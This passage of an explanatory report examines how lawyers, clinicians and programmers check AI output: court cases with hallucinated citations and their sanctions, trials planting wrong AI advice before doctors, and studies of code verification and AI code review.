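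Ignorance of hallucination cannot explain these later filings. The lawyers may have been embarrassed or in a hurry, but they also seem to have treated each false citation as an isolated mistake. That makes sense for a typing error, which implies little about the rest of a brief, but an invented quotation suggests that whoever did the research was not working from the source, so every other citation from the same draft needs checking.

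### The lawyers' own explanations

Some lawyers say they did not know an AI could invent a case. Schwartz testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." His claim was easier to believe in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, than it would be now. Yet Howe told the court in 2026 that he was "not familiar" with CoCounsel and had never used it this way for an appeal.

Some lawyers may also skip checks because they trust a legal brand. Howe did not offer this as an excuse, but the judges warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Vaquill found that only 117 of the database's 587 US entries involving lawyers name the AI tool. Of those 117, roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, and about 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model.

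Others blame a lack of time. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer working with two lawyers from elsewhere said the brief had arrived at the last minute. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules but fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Pfefferkorn, drawing on press interviews and court records, also mentions heavy caseloads, poor health and caring for relatives, all of which caused mistakes long before AI.

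LoDuca said he had trusted a colleague. The K&L Gates lawyers were in much the same position, and the Delaware lawyer cited both reliance on others and a lack of time.

Lawyers give these explanations while facing punishment, so they have a reason to claim ignorance rather than admit they did not care. Castel did not believe Schwartz's claim to have misunderstood "F.3d", the standard abbreviation for a series of federal court reports. He also found that LoDuca had lied to get more time, claiming to be on holiday. The records are therefore better evidence of who sent what to whom than of what anyone believed.

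### How reliable specialist legal tools are

Many legal research tools try to prevent hallucination through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and an LLM writes an answer from them. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the hallucination rates from those tests as 17% to 33%.

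Those tests used older versions, and AI models have improved greatly since then, so the rates are a poor guide to current tools. CoCounsel still produced false quotations after Howe's firm acquired it in August 2025, but one appeal is not enough to estimate a new rate.

Even a low error rate can matter in a long brief. If 1% of citations are wrong and the errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰). A lawyer who finds several briefs in a row to be accurate could wrongly conclude that the next one needs no check.

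### Why a misread case is harder to catch

Some types of error take more work to find than others. The examples below come from *Mata*, *Farris* and *Whiting v. City of Athens*. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes *Whiting*, another Sixth Circuit case.

| Error | Example | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Varghese*, in *Mata* | Enter the citation in a legal database |
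| The case exists, but the quotation does not | A sentence about frivolous claims, in *Whiting* | Search the decision for the quoted words |
| The case exists, but the brief misstates it | *Washington*, in *Farris* | Read what the court decided and why |

The first two checks are quick and need little legal skill, but the third requires a lawyer to understand the decision. A lawyer who looked up *Washington* would have found a real case about the right sentencing rule, and would have had to read on to learn that the court had upheld the increase. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a misused case will pass a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's citation checker, and that a lawyer who skims the case may also miss the misuse.

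Retrieval probably helps most with invented cases. A tool that draws its cases from a real database is less likely to make one up, but the LLM can still misdescribe the cases it finds.

*A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that invented citations were the most common type of error recorded up to December 2025, perhaps partly because they are the easiest for judges and opponents to notice. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). If errors are shifting toward these forms, which are harder to notice, courts will miss more of them, and the fall in recorded cases during 2026 may overstate the improvement.

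Researchers could measure what lawyers miss by giving them briefs with planted errors of each type and recording which sources they open.

### The duty to check and the penalties for not checking

US lawyers had a duty to check their citations before LLMs existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a reasonable argument for changing it. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

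In July 2024, the American Bar Association applied lawyers' professional duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Vaquill quotes the opinion as saying that the amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". The ABA also told managers at law firms to set clear policies on AI. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit was stricter about court filings, writing that lawyers who rely on AI must carefully examine the accuracy of every citation.

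Some courts want lawyers to confirm that they have checked their citations. Florida's court rules now require filings to include a verification that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI but declined to adopt one. The Ninth Circuit required certification from one sanctioned firm for two years.

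Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign such certificates and file false citations anyway. *Mata* supports this, since LoDuca had already declared under penalty of perjury that the filing was true. A certificate might work better if the signer had to name the person who opened each case. The K&L Gates lawyers would then have had to ask Copeland who had opened the cases.

Penalties vary widely. Charlotin's US data, as Langham (2026) reports them in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, include both lawyers and people representing themselves.

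| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 524 | 668 |
| Involving lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 (18.5%) | 58 (8.7%) |
| With a disciplinary referral | 59 (11.3%) | 21 (3.1%) |

The share of cases with either penalty fell sharply, even though lawyers made up a similar share of cases in both years. This contrasts with Langham's view that the crackdown is continuing, though some of the 2026 cases may still have led to penalties later. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers in Vaquill's count, 158 recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000, which may include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

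Courts can treat similar conduct quite differently. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court publicly reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a federal prosecutor, for filing an AI-drafted brief with invented quotations. It said it would ordinarily have gone further, but Renfer had already suffered professionally. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, the Seventh Circuit only reminded another lawyer to take care, over a dissent by Judge Hamilton. The Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

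The penalty depends largely on what lawyers do after someone finds the error. The Fifth Circuit (2026) fined Heather Hersh $2,500 for failing to verify an AI-drafted brief and then not being forthcoming about it, and said that candour would probably have reduced the penalty. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit a mistake quickly, but less reason to look for one before filing, when they may expect that nobody else will notice.

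## What do trials show about clinicians who are given wrong AI advice?

Medical researchers can plant errors in AI advice, give it to practising doctors and count how many errors get through, a count that court records cannot provide. In these experiments, doctors did much worse when the AI was wrong, even when they had training in its faults. It is less clear that the same mistake would have done less damage if it had come from a colleague. AI tools also give correct advice, and in a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than those without it.

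### A trial of physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

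A computer randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group received the AI's recommendations unaltered. For the other, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The scoring plan in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) gave two points for the best final diagnosis and one for a reasonable alternative. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

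| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures come from the preprint; the journal NEJM AI published the trial in 2026. The raw gaps are 11.6 and 14.4 points, and both are larger after the researchers' statistical adjustment.

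The scores appear to cover all six cases, but the AI advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the group given wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on the three with errors. Only about 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop may have been larger among physicians who read a wrong recommendation.

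However, the AI was wrong in half the cases, far more often than a doctor would tolerate in a real tool. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

### Why training and free choice did not remove the effect

Every participant had taken the course, so it may have reduced the effect without removing it. A general course can teach physicians that LLMs make mistakes, but not which of six recommendations contains one. To find that out, they have to work through the cases themselves, which is the effort the recommendations seemed to save. Of the three stages described earlier, the course could increase skepticism but do little for verification.

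Free choice has a similar limit, because physicians choose only whether to open the recommendation. A physician who opens it for a second opinion reads a plausible argument for the wrong diagnosis and may give more weight to the findings that fit that diagnosis. Physicians probably consult the AI most when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to spot its mistakes. The team's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists fatigue, diffused responsibility and cognitive offloading (leaving mental work to a tool) as likely causes of automation bias, but a trial with two groups cannot separate their effects.

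A follow-up trial suggests that physicians do better when they see an estimate of the AI's accuracy on the particular case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them flawed. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating derived from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

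Physicians may have done better because they followed the traffic light instead of ChatGPT's recommendation, not because they checked more. Replacing one automated opinion with another works as long as the three rating models do not make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

### Would a human consultant's mistake have the same effect?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong information from a human consultant also misleads doctors, so the gap in the first trial may not be specific to automation. The trial compared right AI advice with wrong AI advice, so it measured the effect of wrong advice but cannot establish that physicians accepted the advice because it came from a machine.

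Other evidence fits this objection. In Gaube's chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones. Physicians may have trouble rejecting incorrect suggestions of any kind.

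To settle the question, a trial would need two more groups, who would receive the same recommendations word for word, presented as a human consultant's opinion. One group would get the correct versions and the other would get the versions with three errors. Subtracting the gap between these two groups from the gap between the two AI groups would give the part of the effect that is specific to automation. For example, if wrong advice lowers scores by 14 points under the AI label and 11 under the human label, only 3 points are due to the label.

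Such a trial would have to be much larger. According to the estimate in the first trial's registration, 25 physicians per group would be enough to detect an 8-point difference between two groups. Comparing the gap between one pair of groups with the gap between another pair is harder, because all four groups contribute random variation. With 25 physicians in each group, the smallest detectable difference between the gaps would be about 11 points (8 × √2). Detecting an 8-point difference would take about 50 per group, or 200 physicians in total.

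Changing the label would also test only what physicians believe about the source. A real consultant answers questions, has a reputation the physician knows and may sound unsure. Testing the effect of those cues would require groups that talk to real consultants. Adding a group that gets no advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

A wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient whether AI or a human suggested it, but the choice of remedy depends on why doctors accept it. If they defer to AI in particular, teaching them about its weaknesses might help. If they have trouble rejecting suggestions from any source, having them write down their own diagnosis first might help more.

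### Errors in drafted replies to patients

Many health systems now use LLMs to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors online. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

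- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with the child's reply.

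Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft without editing it. Lack of effort was only part of the problem, though. At least 13 physicians missed each error, so at least four edited each faulty draft and still sent the error to the patient. They may have been improving the tone or adding a detail, much as Steven Howe did with his AI-drafted brief.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the physicians became less attentive because most drafts were fine. But no comparison group wrote replies without AI, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes, such as outdated vaccination advice, physicians would have made on their own.

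Physicians in the experiment also had a draft for every message. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. Low use limits the number of AI errors that can reach patients. The frequent editing is less reassuring, because many physicians in the experiment edited a draft without fixing its error.

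### Do clinicians read AI-written visit notes before signing them?

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the visit note, which the clinician then reviews and signs. Hospitals count on this review to catch the scribe's mistakes. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) points out that published studies do not establish that clinicians do this review or that they are good at it. Most studies of AI scribes have measured time saved and workload.

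Editing records offer indirect evidence of checking. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 physicians who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes at a Californian health system in 2024. Editing data were available for 960 notes. Physicians signed 14.9% of these without changing a word, and the median note had 9% of its words changed. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

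The physicians may have read many of the unedited notes carefully and found nothing to change. They also rated 356 drafts for quality and had no concerns about 68% of them. But they judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft incorrectly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed.

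If physicians left these dangerous drafts unedited as often as any others, about 0.8% of all notes (14.9% × 5.3%), or roughly 60 of the 7,545, would enter the record with a serious error and no edits. The actual number of notes with serious errors could be lower, because a physician who spots a serious error will normally fix it. It could also be higher, because physicians could report only the errors they noticed, and edited notes can still contain errors.

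Other studies suggest that most clinicians do read at least part of the draft. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that only 1.9% of 207 clinicians accepted the AI's notes almost unchanged. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* compared drafts with final notes from 200 visits. Clinicians most often changed clinical facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). They changed language style much less often (7.2%).

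Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians about why they edit notes drafted by an AI scribe. Some had found a spouse's transplant recorded as the patient's, and others said the scribe had turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one. These clinicians had clearly read the passages they corrected, but they could not describe errors they had missed. Most were frequent users who had volunteered to be interviewed.

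When surveyed, clinicians admit that they don't check everything AI writes. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, including 56 who used generative AI at least weekly for documents such as discharge letters. They said they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI's output line by line. Those who trusted it more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31), a clearer link than Pyae found among chatbot users. Most used ChatGPT rather than an AI scribe, so the figures may not apply to visit notes.

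Checking a draft can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study of notes made with speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot.

No comparable figure exists for AI scribes, and it would depend heavily on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes drafted by three commercial scribes and found verified failures in 28% to 97% of them, depending on the standard applied. A better test would be to plant known errors in draft notes on consultations that clinicians had just held, then count how many remained after the clinicians signed the notes. Raka and colleagues propose such a test for trainees, using simulated patients.

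### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In an earlier study, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

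| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did far worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong, although the most experienced group resisted them better. The radiologists could see the whole image each time, so they had the evidence to disagree.

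Real tools have also misled clinicians. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which automated readings of heart traces wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

The overall effect of such errors depends on how common they are. In the 40 later mammograms, 30% of suggestions were wrong, so very experienced readers would have rated about 71% correctly (0.70 × 82.3% + 0.30 × 45.5%). If they behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 5% of the time, they would rate about 80% correctly. They might catch a smaller share of errors if errors were rarer, but those errors would also affect a smaller share of patients. Whether the tool helps also depends on how well the same radiologists do without it.

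### The Swedish screening trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

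The results below for cancers found at screening come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Those for interval cancers come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), and the last two rows come from the medical reference service epocrates.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
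| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

At these rates, the AI-supported programme found about 74 more cancers among its 53,043 women than standard reading would have, with 44% less reading work for radiologists.

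Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings. They help reveal omission errors, because a cancer that the software scored as low risk and the single radiologist then missed could later appear as an interval cancer. The trial showed that AI support was no worse than double reading on this measure, but not that it was better.

The trial is consistent with Dratsch's experiment. The Swedish radiologists may also have followed the software on some images where it was wrong. But the trial measured the combined effect of the software's right and wrong output, at the error rate of a real product, and the benefits were larger than the losses. It also tested the decision support together with a second reading of high-risk images, so the gain might come from either or both.

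### Forming a view first or starting from the AI's draft

Some screening programmes keep the radiologist's judgement separate from the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could draw attention to a missed cancer without influencing the first two readings. However, two radiologists still had to read every image, so this arrangement lacks the workload reduction achieved in the Swedish trial.

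A doctor who forms a view before seeing the AI's advice can notice a disagreement and look into it, but one who starts from the AI's draft has to recognise a mistake without that signal. For example, if a parent writes in about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis and the AI drafts a reply about a stomach bug, the physician can send it without deciding what is wrong with the child, which they would have to do if they wrote the reply themselves.

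*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested an AI system that interviewed actors playing patients, then drafted notes and messages for primary care physicians to approve. The physicians accepted the message in 93.3% of cases, with or without changes, and often edited the notes. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited notes and found no significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. The drafts may already have been good enough that there was little to improve.

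By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* studied specialists who saw patients themselves after a chatbot had interviewed them. The researchers found no signs that specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments, and a classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of specialists who had no chatbot report. However, the trial did not test how specialists responded to planted errors, and copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot's assessment matched what they would have written anyway.

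Visit notes fall between these cases. The AI writes the first draft, but the clinician was at the visit and can compare it with what happened. That may be why so many of the edits clinicians make to these notes correct clinical facts, whereas the physicians in Biro's experiment had only an invented message to work from.

These studies differ in the AI's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and the time available, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of whether the clinician or the AI goes first. A trial of AI-first and AI-second workflows tests that directly. Clinicians who have the evidence also may not form their own view of it before seeing the AI's. Dratsch's radiologists had the mammogram and Qazi's physicians had the full case description, but both groups could read the AI's answer before reaching their own.

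## How often do programmers check code that AI wrote for them?

Most programmers say they check the code they ask an AI to write, but only about half say they always do. Often they only run the program to see whether it works. This check comes before any colleague reviews the change, and sometimes no colleague does. Like clinicians editing an AI's draft, programmers have to find mistakes in something they did not write, but programmers can also run it.

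### What developers tell surveys

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 developers, surveyed in October 2025, who had used AI at work in the past year. According to its headline figures, 96% do not fully trust AI code to work correctly, and 48% always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). In the same survey, 38% said AI code takes more effort to review than code by human colleagues.

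Sonar sells tools that check code, and a chapter of the report promotes one of them, so it matters how the company calculated these figures. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale. The 96% includes everyone except the 4% who "completely agree" that they trust AI code to be correct. The 48% includes only those who "completely agree" with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Another 27% somewhat agree with it, and 14% disagree. Counting only the strongest answer makes distrust look higher and checking look lower, which widens the gap between them.

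Nearly half of developers in Sonar's survey do not "always" check AI code, a group that could include someone who checks nine changes out of ten. The headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* presents them all as not checking, and presents extra effort as the reason. Sonar asked only how the effort of reviewing AI code compares with that of reviewing human code, and 27% said AI code takes less.

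Developers who say they "always" check may also mean different things by it, from reading every line to running the program once. Some commit unfinished work to a private copy and test it later, so they could check everything without checking before each commit. The answers do not measure how many errors the checks catch. They also do not separate prototypes from critical systems, though 88% of respondents said their teams use AI for prototypes and 58% for business-critical services. When Sonar asked about effort, 59% said they put moderate or substantial effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 95% said they put in at least some, so few developers seem to skip checking altogether.

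### What the checks consist of

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, surveyed scientists who write their own programs, nearly all at US universities. They asked each scientist to describe one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided the result was acceptable. They then classified the checks in 506 accounts, many of which mention more than one check.

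| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Used intuition or knowledge of the field | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
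| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Worked out the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a second AI | 0.4% |

These shares probably understate what people did, because the researchers counted only checks that respondents mentioned. Someone who looked at a chart must have run the code, but may not have said so. Test suites were also rare partly because of existing habits, since only 28.7% of these scientists regularly wrote unit tests (small tests of individual parts of a program) for any of their code.

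Running the code is a better check for some tasks than for others. In 31 of the 88 accounts of fixing an error, the programmer mentioned no other check. That is fairly reasonable, because the programmer can see whether the error message has gone, although a bad fix can remove the message and leave its cause. A chart can look right and still plot the wrong rows of data, but some respondents thought that looking at it was enough, and one wrote, "I probably accept it immediately."

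Some respondents were much more careful. One made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the AI's code on them. But a different respondent said that the longer or more complicated the code became, "the less I read it".

O'Brien and colleagues also asked how confident respondents were in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. This confidence barely correlated with the number of checks they reported (.05). It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the AI tool (.33) and in their ability to do the task without AI (.30).

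### A program that passes its test and is wrong

Tests and other automatic checks can replace some reading, but each catches only certain kinds of error. Suppose a scientist asks an AI for a function that averages the temperatures from a weather station and ignores missing readings. The AI writes the function and a test for it:

```python
def mean_temperature(readings):
    valid = [r for r in readings if r is not None]
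    return sum(valid) / len(valid)

def test_mean_temperature():
    assert mean_temperature([18, None, 22]) == 20
```

The function removes every reading marked `None`, Python's empty value, and averages the rest. The test passes, and it checks that the function returns 20 for the readings 18, `None` and 22.

However, this station records a missing reading as −999. If a file contains 999 real readings that average 20.0°C and one missing reading, the function returns (999 × 20 − 999) / 1,000, or about 19.0°C. The answer is a degree too low but looks plausible.

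| Check | What happens |
|---|---|
| Run the AI's test | It passes, because the test also assumes that gaps are empty |
| Use a type checker, which confirms that each value is of the right kind | It passes, because −999 is a valid number |
| Run the program on the real file | It gives a believable temperature and no error message |
| Read the code | The reader finds the error only if they know how the station records gaps |
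| Ask a second AI | It can find the error if it has the data or the station's manual |
| Look up the lowest reading in the file | The −999 is obvious |
| Write a test from the station's manual | The test fails, because 18, −999 and 22 average about −320 instead of 20 |

The last two checks work because they compare the code with the data or the manual, neither of which came from the AI. Someone reading the code carefully could still miss the error, because the code does what it appears to do.

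Tests are much stronger evidence when somebody wrote them independently of the new code. A mature project may have thousands of tests from earlier work, which can show that an AI's change has broken something that used to work. They provide little evidence about whether a new feature works, and the AI may write both the code and the tests for that feature.

Many developers also use static analysis, in which software searches code for known kinds of fault without running it. Sonar, which sells such software, reports that 57% use it on AI-generated code. The software applies the same rules to every change, however tired the programmer is, but general rules would not reveal how this weather station records gaps.

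### Using a second AI as the checker

Hardly any of the scientists asked a second AI to check the first, but software companies increasingly have a second AI check code automatically. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI review agents find bugs. They gave the agents 1,000 past changes to open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed, but the researchers didn't tell the agents this.

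The five highest-ranked comments from the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change joined the project, and 64.2% of those that people noticed only afterwards. A second AI could therefore have caught many bugs that got past the original developers, but it would have missed about a fifth of those that human reviewers caught, which is a good argument for using both AI and human reviewers. An agent using Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found only 47.7% of the bugs. Agents are improving so quickly that the July figure of 71.9% may already be out of date.

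Performance was up to 25.5% lower on code from a large company, partly because finding those bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. The agents spent most of their time reading and searching, and the best one ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. They sometimes accepted misleading descriptions of a change, which is a particular concern when another AI wrote the description. The detection rates also leave out false alarms, which take up a programmer's time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid, so people still have checking to do when they use a second AI.

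Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The experts found more of the minor problems, but they didn't find more of the serious ones or save time. So even an AI that can find bugs on its own may not help a person find more of the serious ones.

### Do programmers understand code they produced with AI?

Reading AI-written code is a useful check only if the programmer understands it. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tested this with 69 people: 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person did two programming tasks, one with AI and one without, in varying order, and had up to 75 minutes for each.

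After each task, an LLM wrote questions about the participant's own program, such as where it performed a certain step or why they had chosen a particular approach. The researchers discarded poor questions and marked the answers themselves. Participants could look at their code while answering but could not use AI or search the web.

| Median result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 84% | 35% |
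| Questions answered correctly | 87.5% | 100% |

AI users got much more done but understood their programs slightly less well. After adjusting for the task, the participant's experience and the length of the program, the researchers estimated that using AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 10.8).

The loss was largest on the task where AI helped most. Twelve master's students did two tasks, one of which was writing a set of tests from scratch. On that task, students with AI answered an average of 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 93% for those without it. The groups were very small, but the pattern makes sense, because a programmer who struggles through a task has to learn how its parts fit together, while one who is given a working solution can move on without learning this.

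Most participants could answer most of the questions about what the code did and why, so the experiment does not support the idea that programmers submit AI code they know nothing about. But a person can explain what the weather function does and why without knowing that it mishandles the station's data.

### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

Security faults are hard to find by running a program, because insecure code often works normally. For example, a program that connects to a bank's server should check the certificate that proves the server's identity. If the program accepts any certificate, the connection still works, but an attacker can pose as the bank.

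The best-known experiment on this problem is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022) by Perry and colleagues. They gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks in three programming languages. Those who could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, wrote less secure code than those without it but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

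Other experiments have had more mixed results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In Sandoval and colleagues' study of 58 students, AI raised the number of critical security bugs by at most 10% and made programs more likely to work correctly. Asare and colleagues studied 25 people and found that AI improved security on the more complex problems and had no significant effect on simpler ones.

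Mousavi and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 44 professional developers, who each did one security task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them write working programs but did not make the programs significantly more or less secure overall. The researchers had told the developers that their code would be judged on security, yet only two mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. Many developers did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

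These studies do not establish that AI generally makes programmers' code less secure. The evidence for misplaced confidence is more consistent, but only Perry attributes it to AI. Developers often misused security tools before AI assistants existed, and many of them presumably thought their code was fine too. All four experiments also used old models, with the most recent using Copilot on GPT-4o.

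AI may also change when programmers think about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, reports that they now consider security when reviewing code instead of when writing it. If so, a programmer who skips the review may not consider security at all.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

The programmer's own check matters more if nobody else reviews the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company, using 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told the developers to double their output with AI within a year.

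Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and the depth of review fell.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
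| Reviewed by a person who left a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were later about 310. The number that received a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65 (21% of 310), so people were not reviewing less in total. But the number that no other person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. For those pull requests, any checking the author did was probably the only human check.

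Reviewers do not seem to have paid less attention to AI code than to other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. Code got less review mainly because there was much more of it to review.

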